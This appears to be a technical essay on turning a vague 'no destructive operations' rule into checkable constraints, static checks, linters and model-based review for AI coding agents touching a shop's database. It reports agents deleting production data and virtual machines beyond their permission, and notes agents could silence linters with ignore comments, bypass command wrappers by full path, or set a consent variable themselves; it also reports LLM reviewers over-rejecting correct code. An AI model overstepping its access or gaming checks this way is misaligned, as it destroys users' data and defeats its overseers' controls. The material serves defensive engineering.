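
*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) shows that a monitor that watches a program and stops it before a forbidden step can enforce only safety properties. At any moment, the monitor has seen only a finite beginning of the run. Stopping the program there rules out every continuation, so the monitor may do so only if all of them are unacceptable. The result does not cover monitors that can also change or insert steps.

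Some constraints are about how runs relate to each other. "The job's log must not reveal whether a particular person is a customer" depends on how the log would differ with and without that person in the database. Each log could look harmless on its own. A monitor that watches one run can't enforce that constraint as stated, but it could enforce a stricter one, such as a ban on writing anything from `customers` to the log.

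A monitor can enforce a constraint only if the constraint is a safety property, but that isn't sufficient. The monitor must also be able to detect the forbidden step and prevent it. A monitor that reads the commands sent to the shop's database detects only a deletion from `customers`. To prevent the loss of the orders, it would have to watch the rows inside the database or account for the cascade.

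### Rewriting the shop's rule

The shop can now replace its one sentence with five clauses. These are close to a specification, which is a constraint stated exactly enough for a machine to test or prove.

- C1: No job or migration deletes from, empties or drops a protected table, or a table whose deletion cascades to one.
- C2: All database access goes through one module that uses fixed SQL text.
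- C3: The deployed role has no delete or truncate right on protected tables and owns none of them.
- C4: After a rehearsal, every order that was present before is present and unchanged.
- C5: An exception names the exact change, the table, the approver and a tested backup.

C1 replaces "destructive operations" with three effects and "data" with a list of tables. To complete the list, a checker starts with `orders` and keeps adding any table that has a cascade to a table already listed, until there are no more to add. For the shop, this adds `customers`. If deleting a company's record also deleted its customers, `companies` would be added too. The nightly job deletes from `customers`, so the checker can detect that it violates C1 before anyone runs it.

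C1 also rejects some code that the shop would accept. This version of the job deletes only customers who have no orders:

```sql
DELETE FROM customers
WHERE last_active < CURRENT_DATE - INTERVAL '5 years'
  AND NOT EXISTS (
    SELECT 1 FROM orders
    WHERE orders.customer_id = customers.id
  );
```

The new job does no harm, but it fails the check because it still deletes from `customers`, which is on the list. The shop can fix this by first changing the foreign key so that the database refuses to delete a customer with orders. That takes `customers` off the list, so the new job passes. The old job would now end in an error without deleting any orders.

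Some harmful code passes C1. A job that sets the total of every order to zero deletes nothing, so C1 doesn't apply to it. In the PostgreSQL database, `TRUNCATE customers CASCADE` empties every table with a foreign key to `customers`, even if the key has no delete cascade. After the change to the foreign key, C1's list no longer covers that command. The list of protected tables can also be too short. If the shop stores the items of each order in a separate table and leaves it off the list, code could delete the items and leave the orders empty.

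C2 has little to do with the shop's intentions. Its purpose is to make C1 decidable. Without it, a model could write a line like this:

```python
db.execute("DELETE FROM " + table_name)
```

The name of the table might come from a file or a user, and in general no checker can work out every possible value. C2 requires each statement to be written out in full in one module, where only values, such as the number of years, can vary. Databases don't accept a table name as such a value, so a checker can read the affected tables from the text. C2 rules out some useful code, such as a search page that builds its query from the filters a user has picked. A fixed statement can also call a function stored in the database, and that function may delete orders, so the checker has to read those functions as well or the shop has to forbid them.

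C3 restricts database rights rather than code. It applies to the deployed role, which is the database account that the running application uses. In PostgreSQL, the right to truncate a table (empty it in one step) is separate from the right to delete from it, so the clause has to name both. It mentions ownership because a table's owner can drop the table and restore any missing rights. C3 also stops the `TRUNCATE` command that C1 lets through, because the role would need the truncate right on `orders` to run it.

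But C3 would not have stopped the nightly job, because PostgreSQL carries out a cascade with the rights of the table's owner. A role that may delete customers can therefore remove their orders without any right to delete from `orders`. Migrations are another gap, because they usually run under a different role that owns the tables, which is required to change a table's structure.

C4 concerns the result, whatever code produced it. In a rehearsal, somebody runs the change on a copy of the data and compares the state before and after. If `orders_before` holds the orders as they were, one query makes the comparison:

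```sql
SELECT * FROM orders_before
EXCEPT
SELECT * FROM orders;
```

The query returns every earlier order that is now missing or different, and the change passes if the query returns nothing. New orders don't affect the result. The query would catch both the cascade and the job that sets totals to zero.

A check must compare the result with the state before the code ran. *The Specification Spectrum*, an essay on how precisely developers should state what code must do, gives a test that checks whether each number in a sorting function's result is no larger than the next. A function that always returns an empty list would pass, because the test never compares the result with the input. The constraint "Every order in the table belongs to an existing customer" has the same fault. It is exact and a machine can check it, but an empty `orders` table satisfies it.

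Unlike the original rule, which applied to every run, C4 applies only to the rehearsed run. C4 is also too strict for some purposes. A job that marks orders as dispatched would fail it, so the shop must either keep that status in another table or list the columns that may change.

C5 drops the word "never" because the shop will sometimes have to delete orders, for instance when a fault has created duplicates, and a rule without exceptions leaves people to decide when it applies. Each item in the clause guards against a way permission can go wrong. The exact change matters because a general permission covers whatever the command turns out to do. Madden compares Prisma's old option for accepting data loss to a blank cheque, and contrasts it with the newer `db update -y`, which accepts only the operations listed in the current plan. The agent whose user had named the virtual machines to delete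 also exceeded a specific permission when it deleted three others.

For a constraint that requires approval to be checkable, someone other than the agent must give the approval and record it. According to Prisma, its guard against `migrate reset` has the agent ask the user for consent and then set the variable that lets the command run. The variable shows only that the agent reported consent, which is weaker evidence than an approval the agent could not have written.

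A "tested backup" is one that somebody has restored data from and that is stored where the change can't reach it. azarapersi had no backup. Grigorev had snapshots, but the operation that deleted the data also removed them, and Amazon's support staff needed about a day to restore the data. PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms, kept its backups on the same storage volume as its live database. An agent deleted that volume in April 2026, guessing that it belonged only to the test environment, according to Jacobs (2026) in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*. The newest remaining copy was three months old.

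C5 makes an exception visible, but a checker can confirm only that all four items are present. Only the approver can judge whether the shop should delete those orders.

None of C1 to C4 would have applied to the Supabase incident. The agent's command was neither a job nor a migration submitted for review, it bypassed the application's own code, it didn't use the deployed role, and nobody rehearsed it. The five clauses govern code that somebody proposes to run, so the shop needs a further rule for commands that an agent runs during its session, such as one that bars production connection strings from any file or variable the agent can reach. That rule is also checkable. After the loss, Wisp found its stray credentials by searching every `.env` file in the project's working copies.

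### Constraints that resist rewriting

"Keep the architecture clean" is a common instruction, but it is hard to rewrite as a checkable constraint because it doesn't specify which problem to prevent. Two experienced developers may disagree about whether an architecture is clean even after reading all the code.

Parts of the rule can still be made exact. Sharma divides architectural rules into those that a program can decide and those that need judgement, with examples from the instruction file of Visual Studio Code, Microsoft's code editor. The file allows only certain subfolders in one part of the project, which a program can check from the file paths. "The UI layer must not import from the database layer" is also decidable, because a program can list each file's imports and search for a forbidden one. C2 can be checked in the same way, by listing the files that import the database library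 and reporting any outside the approved module.

Another rule in the Visual Studio Code file forbids a component from using another component's storage keys, the names under which that other component saves its settings, merely to change that component. The folder structure and imports don't show which component owns a key or why the code uses it. ContextCov has a language model judge this and treats the answer as a warning, whereas a violation of an exact rule can block the change. This is sensible because a model's judgement is more likely to raise a false alarm. The project could also make the rule exact by requiring each component to start its keys with its own name.

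Even a complete set of such rules would leave out much of what "clean" means. A project could have no forbidden imports and still contain one enormous module that nobody understands. If the team limited module length, an agent could comply by splitting the module into arbitrary pieces.

If a property can't be checked directly, a team can require people to judge it instead. For example, the constraint "Two maintainers have confirmed in writing that they can explain what each new module is for" can be checked by a finite procedure and leaves a record. Checking it shows only that the maintainers gave their confirmation, so the architecture may still be poor.

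Rewriting a constraint so that it can be checked also takes work, and past a certain point the effort outweighs the benefit. *The Specification Spectrum* argues that a complete formal specification of a real application is often longer and harder to write than the application, so exactness shifts the difficulty from writing the code to writing the specification. The five clauses are practical because they cover one table and one kind of loss. The shop should start with rules whose violation it can't undo, and it can leave clean architecture to reviewers, who can ask for corrections later.

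## Checking the code without running it

A static check examines code without running it, so a reviewer can apply one to every change without putting data at risk. The shop needs static checks for clauses C1 and C2. C1 bans deletions from `orders` and from any table whose deletions cascade to `orders`, and C2 requires all database access to go through one module with fixed SQL text. Methods range from searching for a few words to analyzing the whole program together with its database schema. Most of these methods pass the nightly job.

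### From text to statements

The simplest method is to search the files for a phrase such as `DELETE FROM orders`. This search misses the nightly job, which doesn't contain that phrase. It also misses the same command with a line break after `DELETE`, or with the table written as `public.orders`, and it wrongly flags a comment that mentions the command. A search for `DELETE` alone finds the job, but it also finds every foreign key with an `ON DELETE` rule, including a rule that makes the database refuse the deletion.

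Text search works better for C2, because code normally has to name a library to use it. A search for `psycopg`, a common Python library for PostgreSQL, finds any file outside the approved module that may connect to the database.

A parser can turn source code into a syntax tree, in which each construct, such as a function call, is a node with its parts beneath it. Line breaks and comments don't affect a query on the tree. The fragment below uses Python's built-in parser to report every database call whose SQL is not a fixed piece of text:

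```python
for node in ast.walk(tree):
    if (isinstance(node, ast.Call)
            and isinstance(node.func, ast.Attribute)
            and node.func.attr == "execute"
            and not (node.args
                     and isinstance(node.args[0], ast.Constant))):
        report(node.lineno)
```

`ast.Constant` represents a value written out in full in the code. The expression `"DELETE FROM " + table_name` is an addition, not a constant, so the fragment reports it. The fragment accepts the nightly job, whose SQL is fixed. But it also reports calls unrelated to databases, such as `task.execute(plan)`, and misses the database call in `run = db.execute; run(text)`, because that call uses the name `run` instead of `execute`.

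C1 concerns the SQL, which Python's parser treats as plain text. A checker therefore has to pass that text to an SQL parser and classify each statement by its kind and by the tables it changes. It must look at the whole statement and not just the first word. In PostgreSQL, the following statement deletes orders, although it starts with `WITH` and ends in a `SELECT`:

```sql
WITH gone AS (
  DELETE FROM orders WHERE customer_id = 41 RETURNING id
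)
SELECT count(*) FROM gone;
```

An SQL parser correctly classifies the nightly job as a deletion from `customers`, but a checker that looks only for deletions from `orders` will still let the job through.

### Following values between functions

Sometimes no single file contains the violation. Suppose a model writes a general clean-up function in one file and calls it from another:

```python
# maintenance.py
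def purge(table, cutoff):
    db.execute("DELETE FROM " + table + " WHERE created < %s", [cutoff])

# yearly.py
purge("orders", five_years_ago)
```

A data-flow analysis follows values through a program. The user names the sources, where a value of interest enters, and the sinks, where that value could do harm. The analysis looks for a path from a source to a sink. Here it would trace the text `"orders"` from `yearly.py` to the deletion in `maintenance.py`. CodeQL, the query tool in the study by Morkonda and colleagues, can do this kind of analysis.

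The analysis has gaps where the program passes values indirectly. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) present *QLCoder*, a system that has a model write CodeQL queries for known vulnerabilities. They explain that such queries often need extra steps that specify how a value gets from one place to another. Without these steps, the path breaks off and the query reports nothing.

If `yearly.py` read the table's name from a settings file, the analysis would have to either report every call that gets its table name this way, which causes false alarms, or ignore those calls and risk missing violations. This problem doesn't arise for C2, because the syntax-tree query already rejects `purge`.

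The nightly job also passes the data-flow check. The code contains no deletion from `orders`, so no value flows into one.

### Following the cascade

To catch the job, the checker needs the references between tables. These form a graph, with the tables as points and the foreign keys as arrows. PostgreSQL keeps a list of all foreign keys in a system table called `pg_constraint`, and this query uses it to compute the list of tables that C1 covers:

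```sql
WITH RECURSIVE covered AS (
  SELECT 'orders'::regclass::oid AS tbl
  UNION
  SELECT k.confrelid
  FROM pg_constraint k
  JOIN covered c ON k.conrelid = c.tbl
  WHERE k.contype = 'f' AND k.confdeltype = 'c'
)
SELECT tbl::regclass FROM covered;
```

The codes `'f'` and `'c'` select foreign keys that cascade on deletion. For the shop, the query returns `orders` and `customers`. The checker compares this list with the target the SQL parser found in the nightly job and reports a violation of C1.

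A foreign key can also be set to blank the reference when the row it points to is deleted. Deleting a customer would then leave the customer's orders in place but erase the customer's id from each one. C1 does not forbid this, although the change overwrites rows in a protected table. Adding the codes `'n'` and `'d'`, for references that the database sets to null or to a default value, to the list would cover this case.

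The answer is reliable only if the database being queried has the same structure as production. If the shop builds a scratch database from its migrations and queries that, it will miss any cascade that somebody added to production by hand. Such a gap is realistic, since two of the tables lost in the Supabase incident had never been in the project's migrations. Running the query on production through a read-only account avoids the problem.

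The graph also leaves out triggers, which are code that the database runs automatically when a row changes. A trigger on `customers` could delete orders without any cascade, so the checker has to list the triggers on the tables that a statement changes and read their code.

| Method | Result for the nightly job | Example of a violation it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Search for `DELETE FROM orders` | Pass | The same command with a line break |
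| Syntax-tree query for SQL that is not fixed | Pass | A database call under another name |
| SQL parser, deletions from `orders` | Pass | A command that the program assembles as it runs |
| Data flow from `"orders"` to a deletion | Pass | A table name from a settings file |
| SQL parser with the graph of references | Violation | A trigger that deletes orders |

### Deletions that contain no SQL

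Ordinary programs have several ways of deleting rows without a line of SQL for a parser to find. Many use an object-relational library, which lets a program treat database rows as objects in its own language. With Django, a popular Python framework, the nightly job could read:

```python
Customer.objects.filter(last_active__lt=cutoff).delete()
```

The library writes the SQL while the program runs. Django also normally carries out cascades itself, following settings in the Python code that defines each table, so `pg_constraint` may not list those cascades. A checker for such code has to interpret the library's calls and build the graph from the Python definitions.

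Scripts that start other scripts cause a similar problem. A Python job may run a shell script that runs a file of SQL with `psql`, PostgreSQL's command-line program. A check of the Python code finds only the name of the shell script.

C2 removes most of these cases. A file that uses an object-relational library accesses the database outside the approved module, so a check of each file's imports flags it. A command that the program assembles at run time fails the check that SQL is fixed text. The remaining SQL is all in one module, and a parser can read it in full.

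An import check misses a Python file that reaches the database by starting a shell script, because the Python file itself imports no database library. To cover such cases, the shop can ban `psql` and similar programs from its jobs and have a checker report every place where a job starts another program, so that a reviewer has to read only those places. A determined programmer could still get round these checks, for example by building the library's name from two pieces of text, but a model completing a clean-up task is unlikely to do so.

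### What two migration linters check

A linter is a static checker with ready-made rules. Squawk and Atlas, two linters for database migrations, come closest to addressing the shop's problem, but checking C1 is not the main purpose of either.

Squawk is a linter for Postgres migrations whose stated aim is to prevent unexpected downtime. An older version parses each file with PostgreSQL's parser and runs its rules on the syntax tree, so layout and comments don't affect the check. Squawk has a rule against dropping tables because applications may still depend on them. Another rule, which fits the shop's constraint well, flags `TRUNCATE` with `CASCADE` and recommends removing the `CASCADE`. C1 fails to cover this command once the shop has changed its foreign key.

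Atlas has a category of checks for "destructive" changes, the word that caused trouble in the shop's original rule. Atlas' *Migration Analyzers* lists three such changes: dropping a schema (a named group of tables), dropping a table and dropping a column that holds stored data. By default, any of them makes the lint run fail. An example in Atlas' *Destructive Change Policy* shows a run stopping a migration because it drops a column of old email addresses. Deleting rows is not on the list, so the nightly job is not destructive by this definition.

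Users of the paid version can write their own rules for individual statements as text patterns. One of Atlas's examples allows any `DELETE` that has a `WHERE` and rejects the rest. Its pattern is `DELETE .+ WHERE`, which requires a space before `WHERE`. Taken literally, the rule allows the nightly job if it is on one line but rejects it if `WHERE` starts a new line. Another example rejects every statement that contains `DELETE` or `TRUNCATE`. That would stop the job, but it would also reject a migration that sets a foreign key to `ON DELETE RESTRICT`, which is how the shop would fix its cascade.

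The best opportunity to prevent the loss was the migration that created the cascade. Atlas's public list includes a check for new foreign keys in PostgreSQL, but it concerns how long the database takes to scan the table and the writes it blocks during the scan. Another check reports dropped foreign keys, so it would report the repair. Atlas has more than a hundred other checks that it doesn't list publicly, and one of them may cover cascades. According to Atlas's *Verifying Migration Safety*, teams can also define policies in Atlas's own rule language. Such a policy could ban cascades to `orders`.

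Atlas also looks for SQL that a program assembles unsafely, but scanning for such defects is different from checking C2. When a command includes a variable table name, Atlas recommends a function that quotes the name properly. Quoting prevents injection, but the command still acts on whatever table the name refers to, so it violates C2 with or without the quoting.

A ready-made linter is still useful because it can catch effects that a team might not think to check for. MariaDB, another database, can keep old versions of each row. One of Atlas's checks reports a command that permanently deletes this history but leaves the current rows unchanged, so counting the rows before and after would not reveal the loss.

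Both tools read migrations, so they don't check a nightly job in the application's code unless the team extracts its SQL. Comments in a migration can also turn them off. A line with `squawk-ignore-file` and no rule names disables all of Squawk's rules for that file, and `atlas:nolint` does the same for Atlas's checks. A coding agent could add such a comment to make a failing run pass. Atlas's paid version has a `force` setting that makes the destructive-change check ignore these comments. In other cases, a text search can flag them for a reviewer.

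### Having a model write the check

A checker for C1 and C2 is a small program, so the shop might ask a language model to write it. The evidence suggests that models can often write a correct one, and that when they fail, the checker usually misses violations.

*How Far Can LLMs Go in Generating Android Lint Checks* (Fakorede, Siddique and colleagues, 2026) uses LINTBENCH, a benchmark of 113 checks from Android Lint, the standard static checker for Android apps, to measure how well models write such checks. Each model received a short description of a rule, such as a warning against giving a random-number generator a fixed starting value, and had to write a program that finds violations. The original developers' tests, which the models could not read, determined whether the program worked.

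The table gives the percentage of checks that passed. In the first two columns, the model had only the description. In the other two, it had up to five attempts and received error messages after each failure. In the last column, it also received passages from Android Lint's reference documentation and developer guide.

| Model | One attempt | Any of five attempts | Repair | Repair with documentation |
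|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-Max-Preview | 14.3% | 31.9% | 50.4% | 56.6% |
| Kimi K2.7 Code | 13.3% | 38.1% | 49.6% | 69.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33.1% | 47.8% | 66.4% | 75.2% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 34.3% | 61.1% | 80.5% | 85.0% |

The researchers also tried giving the models worked examples or a skeleton of the program to fill in. Across all these prompts, the success rate for five attempts ranged from 30% to 65%.

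The higher figures depend on tests, which the shop doesn't have. During repair, the model received error messages that included failures from the developers' test suite. These revealed that its check had missed a case, even though the model could not read the test. The column for any of five attempts also depends on tests, because they are needed to identify which of the five programs works. A team with a new rule and no tests would get results closer to those in the first column.

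Many first attempts called functions that don't exist, so they visibly failed to compile. Faulty checks that do compile are more dangerous. Between 53% and 62% of the first attempts that compiled passed the tests, depending on the model, so a reviewer who accepts such a check because it compiles would be wrong 38% to 47% of the time.

After repair, 441 checks across all models and settings compiled but still failed. Of these, 87% missed violations. Almost half reported nothing on code they should have flagged, and another 39% caught only some violations. Documentation helped the models write checks that compile, but it did not significantly change the share of compiled checks that passed. Fakorede and colleagues gave Gemini five more attempts at its 16 remaining failures, and none succeeded.

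The 87% may somewhat overstate how far misses outnumber false alarms. The researchers relaxed the tests to avoid penalising a check for the wording of its messages, so many tests required only a report of the right kind. Extra reports count as a failure only where a test includes clean code that must produce none, and such tests cover only part of what the checks might wrongly flag. The misses are still real failures, and they matter most to the shop because when a check reports nothing, the shop can't tell a missed violation from code that conforms.

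#### Descriptions that leave out the rule

Before running any model, the researchers read 152 candidate descriptions alongside their tests and found that 22 left out something the tests required. For example, the description of a rule about naming events in an analytics service referred readers to the service's documentation but didn't state which names the rule allows, so neither a person nor a model could write the check from the description alone.

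They excluded these cases and others whose tests depended on neighbouring rules, 35 in total. With repair and documentation, the models passed 12.1% of the excluded checks, compared with 71.5% of those in the benchmark. This gap doesn't isolate the effect of vague wording, because some cases were excluded for depending on neighbouring rules. But it does show what could happen if the shop gave a model the rule "never run destructive operations against production data". The model would have to interpret "destructive", and might well use Atlas's interpretation.

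C1 is also difficult to check because the check has to combine Python code, SQL and the structure of the database. Checks that had to combine several kinds of input, usually program code and configuration files, passed 55.3% of the time, compared with 72.2% for checks that read only configuration files.

The models in the study were not the strongest available in 2026, so newer ones may do better. The published checks may also have been in the studied models' training data, which would make the results too favourable. The researchers found no copies of the original programs in the 451 outputs they compared, but they could not rule out partial memorisation.

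#### Giving the model less to write

Examples of right and wrong code make the task easier. Wang and colleagues gave their system both the vulnerable and the repaired version of each program, and counted a query as correct only if it reported the fault in the vulnerable version but not in the repaired one. The system wrote correct queries for 53.4% of 176 known vulnerabilities, compared with 10% for the coding agent Claude Code without the system. For the shop, a correct checker must report the nightly job while the cascade exists, and pass the version that skips customers with orders once the database refuses to delete them.

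Another approach is to have the model fill in a form with fixed fields, from which an ordinary program builds the checker. *Less Is More* (Narasimhan, 2026) compared this with other ways of turning plain requests into queries for Joern, a tool that searches the structure of code. The form produced correct results in 58.3% of trials with Qwen 2.5 72B, against 43.3% when the model wrote the query itself. With Llama 3.3 70B, the figures were 55% and 30%.

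These are small, older models, and the benchmark has only 20 tasks, all of which the form could express. A request outside the form's fields would have failed. But the shop's rules fit such a form well. A person can write and test the checker once, with the SQL parser and the graph query built in. For each new constraint, a model only has to fill in the protected tables and the forbidden effects, and a reviewer can check those few entries by eye.

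### Turning an instruction file into checks

ContextCov, the tool Sharma describes, applies the idea to a whole instruction file. It splits the file into separate rules, and a model sorts them by the kind of check they need. A coding agent then writes the checks, which developers can read and edit before using them.

ContextCov enforces rules about commands with wrapper scripts. A shell looks for programs in a list of folders, and ContextCov puts its own folder first, so when the agent types `npm`, the shell starts a small script of that name. The script examines the command and either blocks it with an explanation or starts the real program. ContextCov checks rules about code by querying the syntax tree, and rules about which parts of a project may depend on each other by searching a graph of imports. For rules that need judgement, it writes criteria for a model to apply.

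The shop could use a wrapper to keep an agent from running `psql`. The wrapper works only if the agent types the program's bare name, so a command that starts with the full path `/usr/bin/psql` would bypass it. Sharma presents the tool as a guard against mistakes by a well-meaning agent, not against an attacker.

ContextCov interprets ambiguous rules strictly. For example, it treats "Use pnpm" (a tool for installing JavaScript packages) as a ban on three competing tools throughout the project. The shop's stricter clauses follow the same reasoning.

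In the evaluation, ContextCov produced 788 checks for 12 Python projects, of which 93 were criteria for a model to apply. The checks reported 5,435 possible violations in the projects' existing code. People examined a random sample of 384 reports and judged 82.8% of them correct.

That percentage is the checks' precision, the share of reports that are real violations. It doesn't measure how many violations the checks missed, because nobody examined the code that passed. A check that reported 10 of a project's 100 violations and raised no false alarms would have 100% precision. The way ContextCov writes checks may even make misses more likely. The agent tests each new check on the project and revises it when the results look like false alarms, but Sharma describes no step for finding violations the check missed.

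Sharma then had a coding agent based on GPT-5.2 work on 300 programming tasks, either with the instruction file alone or with ContextCov's feedback for up to five rounds. At the end, 88.3% of the changes made with feedback had no violations, compared with 67.0% of those made without it. But Sharma counted violations using ContextCov's own checks, and the agent that got feedback could keep correcting its code until those checks stopped reporting errors. The result shows that agents can use error messages to satisfy a check, but not that they followed the underlying rules more often, because a violation that the checks miss would count as compliance in both groups.

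ContextCov made almost no difference when a language model compared the finished changes with the instruction file. The model found no fault in 30.1% of the changes made with ContextCov and 29.2% of those made without it. Sharma explains that the model objected to matters that the checks don't cover. That may be right, but it means the improvement depends on how the changes are scored.

The study also reports that feedback from a model critic made compliance worse, at 50.3%, but this figure is doubtful. The paper gives the same result, 151 clean changes out of 300 with an average of 1.01 violations, whether compliance is measured by ContextCov's checks or by the model critic. Two such different methods are unlikely to produce identical numbers, so one set of figures may appear in both places by mistake. Until this is resolved, the 50.3% is not good evidence against review by models.

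The instruction files are another limitation. Most of the projects' tasks date from before such files were common, so a model wrote the files from contribution guides, existing linter settings and similar material. A program can already check rules that come from a linter's settings. A file written by a team for its own agents would probably contain more rules like "keep the architecture clean".

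According to the benchmark's tests, which do not depend on ContextCov's own checks, the agent solved 57.3% of the tasks with feedback and 53.0% without it. It solved 22 tasks only with ContextCov and 9 only without it. The difference is statistically significant on its own (p = 0.031), but not after a standard correction for Sharma's three comparisons. The safest reading is that the checks did not stop the agent from doing its work.

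### Queries for a single question

Before the shop can enforce C2, it has to find the existing code that breaks it. A model can help write a query for this, which somebody would run once or twice. *Generating Complex Code Analyzers from Natural Language Questions* (Nazari, Sabouri and colleagues, 2026) describes Merlin, which turns a plain-language question about a codebase into a CodeQL query. The shop could ask for every call that sends SQL to the database from outside the approved module.

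Merlin deals with queries that report nothing. It first has GPT-4o write a short sample program that contains what the user is looking for. If the query finds nothing in the sample, Merlin has the model write a broader query to find out why. In one case, a query for comparisons between arrays found none because it accepted only arrays of whole numbers. The broader query printed the types of all the compared objects, which let the model correct the mistake. But Merlin stops as soon as the query finds something in the sample, so a query that catches only some violations can still pass.

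Nazari and colleagues compared Merlin's results with those of existing analysers on 182 questions. Merlin found 64% of the places in the code that those analysers had reported, or 62% when every question counts equally. It also reported many other places, and people who labelled a sample of these found many of them relevant, so the existing analysers are an imperfect standard. Some of Merlin's apparent misses came from vague questions.

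In one study, 18 participants, most of them students, looked for and fixed violations of three coding rules. With Merlin, they were on average 3.8 times as accurate and took 31% less time than with other tools, which could include AI assistants. An incomplete list of old code that bypasses the module is a useful start for the shop's search, but a query that misses a third of the known cases would be a poor way to decide whether tonight's job may run.

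## Review by people and by language models

Static checks can't verify every constraint. The shop protects its orders because the accounts need them, and no list of forbidden commands can cover everything the accounts need. A change could keep every order but shorten a notes field where staff have been recording tax numbers. The harm depends on whether the accountants use those numbers, so somebody has to read the change and judge it. The shop could add a broader constraint: "No change may remove information about an existing order that the accounts need."

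### One constraint at a time

A reviewer who reads a change from top to bottom and asks whether it looks safe leaves no record of what they considered. The following procedure produces one:

1. Take one constraint and read its exact wording, including any exceptions.
2. List every place in the change that could break it.
3. For each place, record the line and the reason it conforms or doesn't.
4. Answer "yes", "no" or "cannot tell" to the question of whether it conforms.
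5. Pass the change only if every answer is "yes".

An answer of "cannot tell" counts as not passed. The reason given for an answer has to be a fact that another person can look up, such as a line of code or a database setting. A reassuring comment in the code doesn't qualify, because the model that wrote the code also wrote the comment.

The nightly job contains only one statement that changes data, `DELETE FROM customers`, but the reviewer has several possible effects to judge:

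| Possible effect | Answer from the change alone | Answer with the database structure |
|---|---|---|
| Customer records disappear | Yes, the shop allows this | Yes |
| Those customers' orders disappear | Cannot tell | No, the foreign key has `ON DELETE CASCADE` |
| A trigger on `customers` alters orders | Cannot tell | Yes, if production has no such trigger |

The fact that decides the outcome is in the old migration, which the change doesn't touch. The job fails under this procedure even if the reviewer doesn't have that file, and the record shows which fact somebody has to supply.

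The same reviewer would probably pass the job if only two answers were possible, since no line in it deletes an order. The model that judged the code for Gunnu and colleagues had to mark each constraint as satisfied or violated. *The End of Code Review* (2026), a position paper arguing for replacing human inspection with coding agents, concedes that a model may silently approve a change where an unsure person would typically speak up. It recommends training reviewing models to answer "I don't know".

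The list of places is the weakest part of the procedure, because nobody asks about a place missing from it. The shop can have a program produce most of the list. Clause C2 puts all SQL in one module, so a parser can report every statement that changes data and the tables each one affects through cascades. The reviewer then only has to judge the effects.

### What the reviewer has to see

Reviews usually start from the diff, the list of lines that a change adds and removes. In *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026), four agents reviewed each of 465 agent-written changes. The reviewers could read the whole repository with their tools, but their prompts excluded unchanged code from the review. The prompts allowed them to report issues that a change "introduced or exposed", which could cover the cascade, but an agent with those instructions would have little reason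 to open an old migration.

For the shop's constraint, a reviewer needs:

- the full constraint, with its exceptions and the reason for it
- the change and any code that it calls
- the foreign keys, triggers and stored functions of the production database
- the settings that determine which database and role the job will use
- the log of the agent's commands, if the constraint also covers its session

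It is easy to forget to give the reviewer the constraint. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) reports small tests on functions that were wrong only by the conventions of a particular trade, such as an insurance premium divided over a fixed 365 days. Models that reviewed the code without being told the convention caught between 0% and 100% of these faults, depending on how obscure the convention was. The percentages mean little with five functions per test, but the models fairly clearly missed faults because they had no rule to compare the code with. Yang and colleagues found that projects spread their rules over several files, so somebody may have to collect them first.

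The log matters because a diff shows only the final changes. In *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?* (2026), four models worked on 500 programming tasks and violated 43.1% of the project policies that applied. Nearly half of these violations happened in intermediate steps. The commands that wiped databases through Prisma's shadow setting would not have appeared in a diff either.

### Models that reject correct code

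Jin and Chen (2025), in *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications*, tested whether models recognise code that meets its requirements. They used three benchmarks with over 700 tasks in total. HumanEval and MBPP contain short Python exercises, and QuixBugs contains algorithms with known defects and their corrections. For each task, they gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash a description and a correct solution, so the right answer was always "yes".

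When the prompt asked only for a verdict, the models accepted between 52% and 80% of the correct solutions and wrongly rejected the rest. When the prompt also asked for an explanation and a corrected version, GPT-4o's acceptance rate on HumanEval fell from 52.4% to 11.0%. The paper describes a general drop of 20 to 40 percentage points, but its results show a drop that large only for GPT-4o. Claude's rate fell by 2 to 11 points and Gemini's by at most 6.

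A test with only correct code can't measure misses. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, therefore paired each correct solution with a faulty one and tested five models. Their paper calls the rejection of correct code a "false negative", whereas here it is a false alarm. These are the percentages for HumanEval, first with a verdict alone and then with an explanation and a correction:

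| Model | False alarms, verdict alone | False alarms, full prompt | Misses, verdict alone | Misses, full prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2% | 73.2% | 2.4% | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2% | 36.0% | 2.4% | 0.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6% | 34.1% | 8.5% | 5.5% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 35.9% | 48.8% | 6.7% | 4.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3% | 84.1% | 17.1% | 6.1% |

The longer prompt made every model stricter, which raised false alarms and lowered misses. The pattern was less regular on the other benchmarks. On QuixBugs, for example, Llama's misses rose from 27.5% to 30%.

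Some extra strictness might be worthwhile, but a reviewer can avoid every miss by rejecting everything, and GPT-4o came close to doing that on MBPP. Its false alarms rose from 184 to 451 while its misses fell by about 19, which is roughly 14 extra false alarms for each miss avoided.

False-alarm rates vary between studies. When asked only for a verdict on HumanEval solutions, GPT-4o wrongly rejected 47.6% of the correct ones in the 2025 study and 26.2% in the 2026 study. A team can't assume that either rate applies to its own prompt and code.

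#### Reasons and remedies

Jin and Chen categorized 4,190 explanations that models gave for rejecting correct code. Almost half claimed that the logic was faulty, often without giving an example. Another 14% cited a requirement that wasn't in the description. Jin and Chen suggest requiring the model to cite the exact clause the code violates and give an input that demonstrates the violation.

The 2025 study tested a prompt that resembles the procedure above. The model listed the obligations in the description, then marked each as satisfied or not. This raised acceptance of correct code in seven of nine combinations of model and benchmark, compared with asking only for a verdict, but lowered GPT-4o's acceptance rate on MBPP from 63.7% to 48.3%. The study included no faulty code, so the prompt may also have made models miss more faults.

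Another remedy checks the model's rejection against its own correction. A program runs the original and corrected code on the same tests, and overturns the rejection if both versions pass and behave alike. Across the five models, this reduced the average false alarm rate on HumanEval from 54.8% to 16.3%, while misses rose slightly for most of them. But the method can overturn a correct rejection if the tests don't expose the fault. Suppose a model correctly rejects the nightly job and adds a condition that spares customers with orders. No customer in the job's existing tests has any orders, so both versions behave alike. Unless the method's extra generated tests include an order, the program would overturn the rejection.

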